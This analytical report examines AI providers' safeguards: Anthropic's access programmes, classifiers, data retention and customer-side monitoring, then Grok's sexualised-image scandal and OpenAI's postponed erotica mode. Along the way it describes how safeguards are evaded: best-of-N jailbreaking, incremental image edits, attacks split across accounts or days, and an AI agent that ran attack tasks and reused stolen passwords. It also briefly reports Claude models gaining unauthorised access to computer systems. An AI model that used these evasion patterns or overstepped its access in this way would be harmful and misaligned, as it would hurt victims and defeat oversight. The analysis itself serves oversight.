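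Some customers also use Mythos indirectly. Since August, companies on the Enterprise plan have been able to run it inside Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests patches. They pay the standard token price and don't need separate approval for Mythos. Anthropic argues this is much less risky than direct access, because the customer receives only findings and patches and can't ask the model for an exploit.

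The distinction is sensible, though a list of unpatched flaws would still help an attacker. Anthropic says Claude Security is for code the customer owns, but its announcement doesn't explain how it checks ownership. A company could upload somebody else's open-source project. This makes Claude Security the nearest thing Anthropic sells to a paid unlock, although the customer gets far less than full access to Mythos. The difference has mattered less since September, when Anthropic began letting everyone look for flaws with Fable 5.1.

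Anthropic passes the first test more clearly than Google did with BLOCK_NONE, which people could turn on without approval through another Google service. For ordinary Fable users, a weaker model still handles the more dangerous work, and Anthropic limits what approved firms can pass on to their clients.

### Biology

Anthropic's older biology classifiers blocked only a narrow range of questions about weapons. Anthropic widened them for Fable 5 because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because the model had become better at real scientific work.

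One of its tests used adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Although Anthropic had not trained Mythos-class models for the task, they were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the viruses' outer shells. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Researchers lose a lot when they can't use the model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 helped its own protein designers do parts of drug design about ten times faster. The August update to Fable's classifiers helped people with elementary biology and medical questions, but Anthropic confirmed later that month that Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug development. Academic scientists could apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but would still have to use Opus for biology.

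In June, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers to a separate access programme within weeks. By late August, it had worked with the US government to enrol the first participants. In September, it named the scheme the Life Sciences Verification Program and said it would soon open enrolment to scientists. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point, so a vaccine researcher at a British university would have had to wait. The Cyber Verification Program, which approves users for security work, leaves the biology safeguards in place.

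In June, Anthropic said it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists. By September, it was instead offering them safeguards designed for professional research. The new version could be safer, because the model might still refuse to help an approved researcher with something that no legitimate project needs.

There is good reason to move more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity, because a software company can patch a flaw after an attack, but nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread. The delay still hinders honest researchers. Anthropic has not published entry requirements as detailed as those for security work, so it is too early to judge the biology programme on the second test.

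### The quick release and the November pause

Anthropic had a strong commercial motive to release Fable 5 quickly. It was the company's best and most expensive public model, and every month of delay would have given competitors time to catch up. Anthropic said openly that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

This was a better compromise than releasing the model with weak safeguards, because it mainly inconvenienced users whose harmless requests went to Opus, while weak safeguards would have harmed strangers. But the hurry may also have reduced safety. The UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test, and Anthropic launched the model anyway. A longer test might have found the weakness that Amazon's researchers discovered after the release. Soon afterwards, temporary US export controls interrupted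 access to both models, as HLTH (2026) reported.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei said the pause had delayed some launches.

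He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. News reports tended to treat the training delay and the release pause as a single decision. The delay is meant to improve security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values), while the pause concerns misuse by customers, so the pause is the more relevant evidence on whether Anthropic lets revenue weaken its refusals.

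Anthropic gave up sales of new models that it could otherwise have launched, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. This is fairly strong evidence that the company doesn't always put revenue first. Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

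But the pause may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. The company had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it could easily afford to wait, and it kept selling its existing models. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

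The rise in the share price doesn't prove that the pause was good for business, because investors may also have been reacting to rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, which were circulating at the same time. However, Anthropic had a reputation to repair. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of critics had declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

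Anthropic also hasn't said what was wrong with the classifiers. If they were missing harmful requests, the pause protected the public at Anthropic's expense. If they were blocking too many harmless ones, Anthropic may have been avoiding another launch that annoyed its customers. Amodei's reference to the standard that "more capable models require" fits the first explanation better, since the company was willing to launch with many false refusals in June.

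Amodei was referring only to general release, so he did not rule out giving new models to approved customers first. That could be a sensible precaution, as it was with Mythos Preview, but it would also make approval more valuable. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it. If a competitor releases a much stronger model before the classifiers are ready, Anthropic will have to either lower its standard for release or risk losing customers.

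## Anthropic's data retention rule and the customers exempted from it

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it required all customers to let it store their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. Businesses that had relied on zero data retention (ZDR) could no longer use it with the company's strongest models. Twelve weeks later, Anthropic restored ZDR for some of them, before the monitoring system that was supposed to replace the stored records was ready.

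### Why Anthropic wanted the records

The rule applies to Covered Models, Anthropic's name for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and therefore more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The rule also applies when customers use these models through another company's cloud service.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request, often hundreds of times, until a version gets past the safeguards. Another is an espionage or extortion campaign, in which no single request has to look alarming.

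By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. If its software flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic normally deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days. It may keep flagged ones for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

The rule made no difference to people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Organisations with ZDR had to give it up only where they wanted the best models. They could keep it on older Claude models, or turn on storage in one workspace and leave it off in the others.

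### What customers objected to

Some of the loudest complaints came from users of Amazon Bedrock, a service where Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells models from several developers. Bedrock had always kept customers' data inside AWS. In June, AWS told customers that Anthropic required 30-day retention and human review for Fable 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that customers had to choose a setting that sent their data to Anthropic. A German user called this "a deal breaker". Another user had a contract with AWS that covered patient records but none with Anthropic.

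Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own internal use. According to Willing, this was because storing such data breaks privacy rules, including the European Union's GDPR.

The GDPR lets a company use a supplier that stores personal data if the company has a legal basis and a suitable contract. Much of the work InfoQ describes involves meeting these conditions, for example by amending contracts, updating lists of suppliers and checking the legal basis for each use. US health privacy law doesn't require immediate deletion, and Anthropic offers a service for patient data that allows storage under extra protections. These laws don't generally forbid storage, though the paperwork can take a large bank months.

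Human review is a more serious legal obstacle. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers lack the clearance that the customers' own employees have.

AWS has since addressed part of the Bedrock complaint without exempting anyone. By early November, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that AWS itself stored the retained data, did any human review and shared nothing with the companies that made the models.

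### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 19 August, OpenAI promised business customers that it would keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also previewed a new monitoring system, Private Safety Processing. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's demand for 30 days of logs.

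Anthropic responded on 1 September with its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. If a bank, for example, uses EFS with all its privacy options turned on, the bank's prompts and Claude's answers go into cloud storage that the bank controls, encrypted with the bank's own key. Monitoring software scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or activity that suggests a stolen password.

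If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team collects the report and investigates using the bank's own records. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's staff can read the conversations.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, although the bank pays its cloud provider for the storage. The bank also gives up some features, including large batches of requests and the agents that Anthropic hosts.

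Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* on 24 November that EFS had launched as a public beta. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, adds that it worked on Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service still to come. In early December, Anthropic's help pages still described general availability as a future step. Customers also have to be eligible, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that filling in the form doesn't guarantee access.

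Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from September, and later on Fable 5.2, which it designated a Covered Model on 9 November. On Bedrock, this temporary exemption runs until 31 December. After that, AWS will store all traffic to its listed Fable models for up to 30 days.

### What monitoring the temporary exemption removes

The real-time classifiers still check exempt customers' requests to Fable and can pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results and may keep the text of a conversation that its systems flag. If they flag nothing, Anthropic does not keep the text after Claude has answered.

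This is enough to catch one of the attacks that Anthropic used to justify the rule. Suppose an attacker sends 300 variations of a forbidden request, and each has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the classifier would block about 297 of them, and Anthropic could tell from the long run of blocks in the results that something is wrong, without having the text.

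A campaign made up of harmless-looking requests is much harder to spot. Suppose a thief has stolen an insurer's API key. On Monday, the thief asks Claude to identify the software on a group of servers. On Tuesday, the thief asks about a published flaw in one of those programs, and on Thursday, the thief requests a script that copies a large database quickly. The insurer's IT staff might make any of these requests. Software with access to the whole week's traffic might detect that the servers don't belong to the insurer. But no classifier has flagged the requests, so under the temporary exemption there is no text left to compare.

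Real attackers spread their work out this way. Pogorelec describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted about 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

The exemptions also prevent Anthropic from checking whether exempt customers have already used a newly discovered jailbreak. For other customers, it could search a month of stored traffic.

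The exemptions matter even though the exempt customers are mostly established businesses. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. An honest customer's AI agent can also act in ways the customer did not intend. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

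### When customers review their own alerts

EFS brings back monitoring across requests, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that regulated firms now have to staff the alert queue themselves, because nobody at Anthropic reads the alerts.

This may well be an improvement when the problem is a stolen key, a dishonest employee or a stray agent. The bank knows which servers it owns and whether a manager approved a test, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to ask. The bank also has a strong reason to stop a thief using its account.

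The arrangement works badly when the customer misuses the model. If the owner of a small firm uses Claude to break into a competitor's network, the alert about the attack goes to the owner. Even an honest company may be slow to investigate something that could embarrass it. Anthropic's September announcement doesn't set a deadline for reviewing alerts or require customers to report what they find. Anthropic could fix part of this without reading anyone's data, for example by having its software restrict an account when a serious alert goes unanswered for three days.

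Attacks that use several customers' accounts are another weak point. Anthropic says effective detection has to compare activity "across time and accounts", but under EFS, each customer's records can sit in separate storage with a separate key. If a criminal group steals access to five companies' accounts and splits the work equally among them, each company's records may look fairly innocent. Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement whether the software can compare one customer's activity with another's.

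### Fewer refusals and no stored records

During the temporary exemption, the real-time classifiers are the main remaining protection. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes the cybersecurity classifiers for security professionals, so they get fewer refusals.

The programme normally requires data retention, but Anthropic exempts the internal work of organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos. The temporary exemption Anthropic offered in September covered only Fable, which has the full safeguards. The programme extends it to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

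Suppose a bank has both an exemption from the retention rule and approval for penetration testing. One of its testers asks Mythos for a working exploit, and the classifier allows the request because the bank has approval. Anthropic keeps no copy of the exchange. If the tester then uses the exploit against another company, Anthropic has very little evidence.

Mythos can still refuse requests, and classifiers still block some activities that no approval covers. The bank must also run background checks and use devices it controls, and its testers can't use API keys at this level of access. These requirements do more to keep thieves out than to reveal what an approved tester is doing.

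Anthropic at least limits the exception to internal work. A firm that uses the programme's models to build a defensive product for its clients must keep data retention on. This is sensible, because Anthropic knows less about the clients than about the firm it approved.

Only exempt organisations can currently join the programme through Bedrock. The programme requires human review of automated flags by default, and Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't support this yet. Exempt organisations don't need the review. AWS mentions possible review by its own staff, so Bedrock may lack a way for Anthropic's reviewers to see the flags.

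If two equally qualified security teams apply through Bedrock, only the one exempted from 30-day storage can join, which is backwards. Anthropic probably didn't intend this, but it tells Bedrock customers to ask their account team about an exemption, so a team that wants fewer refusals has a reason to ask for less monitoring too.

Customers can instead join the programme through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service on which Anthropic handles the retained data, if retention is on. Anthropic says it is also working to admit more Bedrock customers, including those that use EFS.

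### How OpenAI handles the same problem

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also looks for patterns across related requests, but it sends the alert to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI receives a narrow signal without the prompts or answers. OpenAI requires customer-controlled storage for the version that counts as zero data retention (ZDR). Customers can investigate using their own records and may choose to share them with OpenAI, for example to support an appeal.

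In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate cases itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). With EFS, Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI, since the customer can hold both the case and the alert.

| Arrangement | Who stores ordinary prompts and answers | Monitoring across requests | Who gets the alert |
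|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes | Anthropic or the cloud provider |
| Anthropic's temporary ZDR | Nobody | Only of classifier results | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's EFS with all privacy options on | The customer | Yes | The customer |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Yes | OpenAI |

OpenAI's design is safer when the customer is dishonest. OpenAI can't read the evidence, but it learns that something may be wrong and could ask questions or restrict the account.

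OpenAI is also stricter about combining ZDR with fewer refusals. It says a project with ZDR needs Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI therefore adds monitoring when it removes refusals, which Google and Microsoft fail to do when they let customers turn off filters. Anthropic could have required EFS for customers who use Mythos without the normal storage.

According to its help page, however, OpenAI sets this condition only for GPT-6 Cyber, not for the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, which also refuses very little. OpenAI was also more lenient over the summer, when its safety systems for ZDR customers judged each interaction separately, while Anthropic required 30 days of records for its best models.

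### Revenue or legal duty

Anthropic may well have given in to protect its revenue. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of the company's income and that it was preparing to go public. Customers were hesitating to use its best models, and OpenAI had just promised them what they wanted. According to Willing, Anthropic presented the change, along with changes to its prices, as a response to customer feedback.

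Anthropic's choice of which customers to exempt also fits this reading. The June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, so a lawyer who works alone and pays for a Pro plan can't get the exemption, despite owing clients the same confidentiality as a large firm. Anthropic says the new arrangements are for organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make it difficult for Anthropic to hold their data. It contacts eligible organisations directly and lets others apply, but doesn't publish the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much a customer's size matters.

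The other reading is that Anthropic found a way for regulated customers to meet their legal duties without giving up detection. It consulted more than 100 customers, including the security chiefs of some of the largest US banks. If it had cared only about sales, it could have brought back ZDR permanently, which would have been cheaper than building a new system. It also kept the 30-day rule for everyone else. A consultation of that size must have taken longer than the 13 days between the two companies' announcements, so OpenAI's offer probably didn't prompt EFS, although it may have sped up the temporary exemption.

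The second reading fits EFS fairly well, but it doesn't explain the temporary exemption. Eligible customers could have stayed on older Claude models with ZDR until the beta was ready in late November. No law required them to have Fable in September, though waiting would have had some downside because banks also use these models to find flaws in their own systems.

To pass the third test of refusal integrity, a provider must monitor approved use and keep it within the approved scope. The temporary exemption fails this test, most clearly when combined with the Cyber Verification Program, because Anthropic then forgoes stored records for the customers whose requests it blocks least. EFS does much better, but it relies on customers to investigate themselves.

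The temporary exemption also fails the fourth test, that safeguards should not loosen because customers threaten to leave. Anthropic had not found that the risk was lower than it thought in June. In the announcement restoring ZDR, it wrote that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was "not sufficient", but it then did largely that for the exempt customers' ordinary traffic, and later did the same with a newer model. In its favour, Anthropic described the exemption as temporary from the start and can withdraw it. AWS has published an end date, so it should be clear by January whether Bedrock customers really have to move to EFS or accept storage.

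## Sexual content for paying or verified users: Grok and ChatGPT

On 9 January 2026, the social network X began letting only paying subscribers use its chatbot, Grok, to make images in public replies. For about two weeks, users had been asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Three months earlier, OpenAI had announced a plan to let verified adults use ChatGPT for erotica. Both companies made access depend on who the customer is. That is reasonable for erotica, because the main reason to refuse it is that the reader may be a child, but not for sexualised pictures of strangers, because they harm someone other than the customer.

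### From a free feature to a paywall

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, introduced Grok's image editing on X in December 2025. The tools were free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A user could publicly reply to somebody's photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that such images used to require a separate tool, an upload and a place to publish the result.

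On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. X had a commercial reason to let this continue. Its head of product said on 6 January that the site had just reached its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images.

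The paywall appeared overnight between 8 and 9 January. Non-subscribers received a message from Grok that image tools were for paying customers: "You can subscribe to unlock these features." A subscription cost $8 a month, according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*. This was a simple paid unlock, since X did not check the purpose of a request or whether the person in the photograph had agreed to it.

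The paywall was a poor way to decide who could edit images. A Reuters reporter asked Grok to edit a picture of himself to show him in a bikini, and Grok replied that the tool was for subscribers (Arab News' *Musk’s AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026)). A subscriber could still request the same edit to a picture of someone else.

The restriction was also easy to avoid. *After 'digital undressing' criticism, Elon Musk's Grok limits some image generation* (Gold, 2026) found that it covered only requests made by tagging Grok in a post. Anyone could still use the "edit image" button on pictures uploaded to X, and Grok's separate app and website still made images for free. Futurism (2026) cites Wired's reporting that the website was producing extremely graphic material, including images of apparent children.

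Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, before it was clear whether the paywall worked. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal.

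### Counting the images

Several groups measured how much of Grok's public output was sexual, using different definitions. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted an image as sexual if it showed anyone in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so a man's joke picture of himself in swimming trunks would count.

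AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) checked over 20,000 images for people in "minimal attire". Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), counted what the Grok account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The only count from just after the paywall is also hers, reported second-hand in The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*.

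| Period | Counted by | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December to 8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of images |
| 1 to 7 January | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Published 5 January | AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| 5 to 6 January | Oh | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85%, or 6,700 an hour |
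| After the paywall | Oh | Images described as harmful | About 60%, or 1,500 an hour |
| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Sexualised images of real people that a user explicitly requested | About 3% of conversations with an image |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 images in its sample that likely showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this extrapolates to an estimated 23,338 across all of X. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, without accounting for mistakes in judging age.

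### The effect of the paywall and of the later block

Oh's two counts are the best evidence on what the paywall did by itself. Her figures imply that Grok's public output fell from about 7,900 images an hour to 2,500. Sexualised images fell by 78%, while other images fell by only about 15%, from roughly 1,200 an hour to 1,000. This fits the price-filter example if most of the abusers were casual users following a craze.

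The real reduction in abuse was probably smaller than Oh's counts suggest. She counted only images from the Grok account, so she missed any made by people who had moved to the free button, app or website. The craze may also have been fading already. Her totals are well below the average of about 20,000 images an hour implied by the New York Times figures, so she may have missed many images. This matters less if she missed a similar share both times.

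A fee also doesn't stop people who have already paid it. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose pictures users had turned into explicit images, said that many of the accounts targeting her belonged to verified users. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, quotes her calling the paywall "not effective at all". According to Oh's figures, most of the images Grok made publicly for paying customers were still sexualised, and it made about 19 times as many of these sexualised images an hour as the other leading sites for such images had averaged before the paywall.

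The block on 14 January removed the exemption for subscribers. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and website still made sexual images in private. Wired's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* also reported tests in which the limits were inconsistent.

Fontana and colleagues provide the only large count from after the block. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and used an AI model to examine 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. The model flagged 2,643, and one person checked them all, confirming 1,526 in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made it.

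A large fall in abuse seems likely, though nobody can say exactly how large. The earlier figure of 65% of images and the later 3% aren't directly comparable, because Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and a real person, while the earlier counts were mostly based on how much clothing people had on. Fontana and colleagues also couldn't retrieve the images in another 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those images for being abusive. Even if all of them were abusive, the share would be below 6%.

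The block probably contributed more to that fall than the paywall did, because 60% of the images were still sexualised when only the paywall was in place. Their effects are hard to separate completely, because Futurism's *Chopping Grok* describes the January paywall as temporary, so some of the images in the later sample may have come from free users. By 17 March, X had reserved the whole "Ask Grok" feature for subscribers, including ordinary questions (Newser's *Musk's New Grok Move Is a 'Sign of Desperation'* (2026)).

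The later sample also suggests how people got around the block. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a request for swimwear, the clothing X had singled out, while 28.4% involved a request for a particular costume, such as a bunny suit. Three-quarters combined at least two kinds of change. A user might first ask for a different pose and then for a shorter hem, and neither request looks very alarming on its own. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation, including the pictures.

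### Whether payment made abusers traceable

According to Kapoor, xAI limited image tools to subscribers so that anonymous users couldn't abuse them. X holds subscribers' payment details, which could help the police find someone who makes an illegal image. The domestic abuse charity Refuge harshly criticised the paywall but accepted that it might "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability".

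Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. Careful abusers can do this, but many of these users posted their requests publicly under their own accounts, so a card number would probably have identified many of them.

The larger problem is that X added traceability to requests made by tagging Grok, which needed it least because they were already public and tied to an account. The app and website were private and free, so someone who wanted to stay anonymous could use those instead.

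Tracing an abuser also achieves little unless somebody acts on the information. Musk promised that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in a sample from the Center for Countering Digital Hate were still on X on 15 January. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts.

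In the February and March figures, 170 of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases had made more than one such request, and they accounted for 56% of cases. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of cases, or about 34 each, and the figures cover only a sample of Grok's conversations. A company that was using its account records to stop abusers should have noticed these nine. X may have suspended some of them, but not quickly enough to stop them from making repeated requests.

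Victims are left with reporting the images, which has often not worked. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which X removed no images within three weeks when they were reported as non-consensual sexual content, but removed such images quickly after copyright complaints. Refuge adds that conviction rates for intimate image abuse are very low, so even a victim who learns who made an image has little reason to expect a prosecution.

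### Whether X profited from abuse

Refuge called the paywall "the monetisation of abuse". A spokesperson for the UK prime minister similarly complained that X had merely turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service". Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents in which Lefkowitz also concluded that the paid tier monetised the feature without dealing with the risk.

This is a fair description of what X did. Someone without a subscription who asked Grok to undress a stranger got a link to a payment page and was not told that the request was wrong. Subscribers who made the same request got the image, so the refusal depended entirely on payment.

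The charge is less convincing as an explanation of why X did it. Even if 100,000 people had subscribed just to make these images, almost certainly an overestimate, they would have brought in $800,000 a month, and xAI had just raised $20 billion from investors. The attention the images brought to X was probably worth more than the subscriptions, and the paywall reduced that attention.

X could have switched off image editing for everyone as quickly as it restricted the feature to subscribers, so the need for a fast response doesn't by itself explain the restriction. A filter that recognises real people in revealing clothing takes time to build, but X could have kept editing off until the filter was ready. Instead, it kept the tool running for subscribers, who would otherwise have lost something they were paying for, and left the free routes open as well.

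The paywall clearly fails the first two tests of refusal integrity, because unapproved users could get the images in other ways and approval depended only on payment. On the third test, X had records it could have used to monitor subscribers but seems to have made little use of them. X would have failed the fourth test if it had loosened its safeguards to stop customers leaving, but there is no evidence that it did. It tightened its rules within a week, though under pressure from governments. The safeguards may have been weak for reasons unrelated to customers, since Gold reports that before the scandal Musk had complained about the limits on Grok's image tools, and that three senior safety staff had left xAI.

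### What regulators had decided by December 2026

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It called the block of 14 January "a welcome development" but kept the case open. By its latest update, on 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include preventing users from encountering intimate image abuse and child abuse material (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had not yet issued even a provisional finding and hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

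If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. A paywall is not much of a defence, because the duty is to protect everyone in the UK who might see illegal images, and subscribers' images still appeared in the feeds of people who didn't subscribe.

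Ofcom has less power over Grok's app and website. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom says current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. The routes that X left free in January were therefore among the hardest for Ofcom to regulate. The UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, opened a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

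On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, and it later opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still treated the case as a test of whether the EU could enforce that law. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the same week, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only to enforce the ones it had.

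In the United States, California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. Three senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. It is less clear who would be liable in court. US law generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, but here the company's own chatbot made the images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Nolan that the greatest legal risk came from laws on child sexual abuse material.

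Regulators had thus made the images riskier for X within days, mainly by threatening it. Eleven months later, neither Ofcom's case nor the Commission's had led to a penalty that would show other companies what they might face for a similar decision.

### OpenAI's postponed plan for erotica

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults, a plan people came to call ChatGPT's adult mode. This plan was much easier to defend, because written erotica for adults is generally lawful and need not involve any real person. Refusing it to an adult can reasonably count as a false refusal.

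ChatGPT's option for adult content had not launched by September 2026. The Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that OpenAI had repeatedly postponed the option because of a series of difficulties, that it had no launch date, and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content for everyone. OpenAI had not formally dropped the plan, which the article says depends on reliable age checks and keeping minors out.

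OpenAI tied the permission to age, not to a subscription. If it made adult mode a paid feature, it could treat a bank card as some evidence of age, as the game developer using Gemini planned to. That evidence would be weak, because a teenager can use a parent's card. A paywall would also exclude the many adults with free accounts, whom the plan was meant to include.

OpenAI probably lost some customers because of the delay. xAI already had a "Spicy Mode" for sexual images, and an adult who wants erotica can easily try another chatbot. The delay is modest evidence that OpenAI doesn't loosen safeguards just because competitors have looser ones, though the company may have been worried mainly about lawsuits or bad publicity.

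### Estimating and verifying age

OpenAI already tries to identify users who are children, but for a different purpose. In August 2026, it began moving them to ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version without romantic language or suggestions that the chatbot has feelings. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version applies to every user under 18 whom OpenAI can detect. According to Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, enrolment is automatic, so teenagers don't have to give their age.

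Estimating users' ages is a sensible way to decide who gets extra protection, because not every adult has to show identification, but it is riskier for deciding who gets erotica. Suppose 1,000 people ask for erotica, 100 of them under 18, and the system correctly identifies 90% of the minors but misclassifies 5% of the adults. It would give erotica to 10 minors and refuse 45 adults.

OpenAI could instead require an identity document from everyone the system judges to be an adult. If that check caught nine of the 10 remaining children, 855 adults would also have to hand over a document, or 95 for each child caught. Many people would dislike giving a company proof of their identity along with their sexual fantasies, and a leak would be very damaging. These figures are invented, but any real system involves the same tradeoff between letting some children through and checking many adults.

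Real age checks also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. During its investigation, Ofcom found that X's age-restricted pornography was sometimes available to users who had not proved they were adults. This happened only under specific conditions and had little to do with Grok. X fixed the problem after Ofcom raised it.

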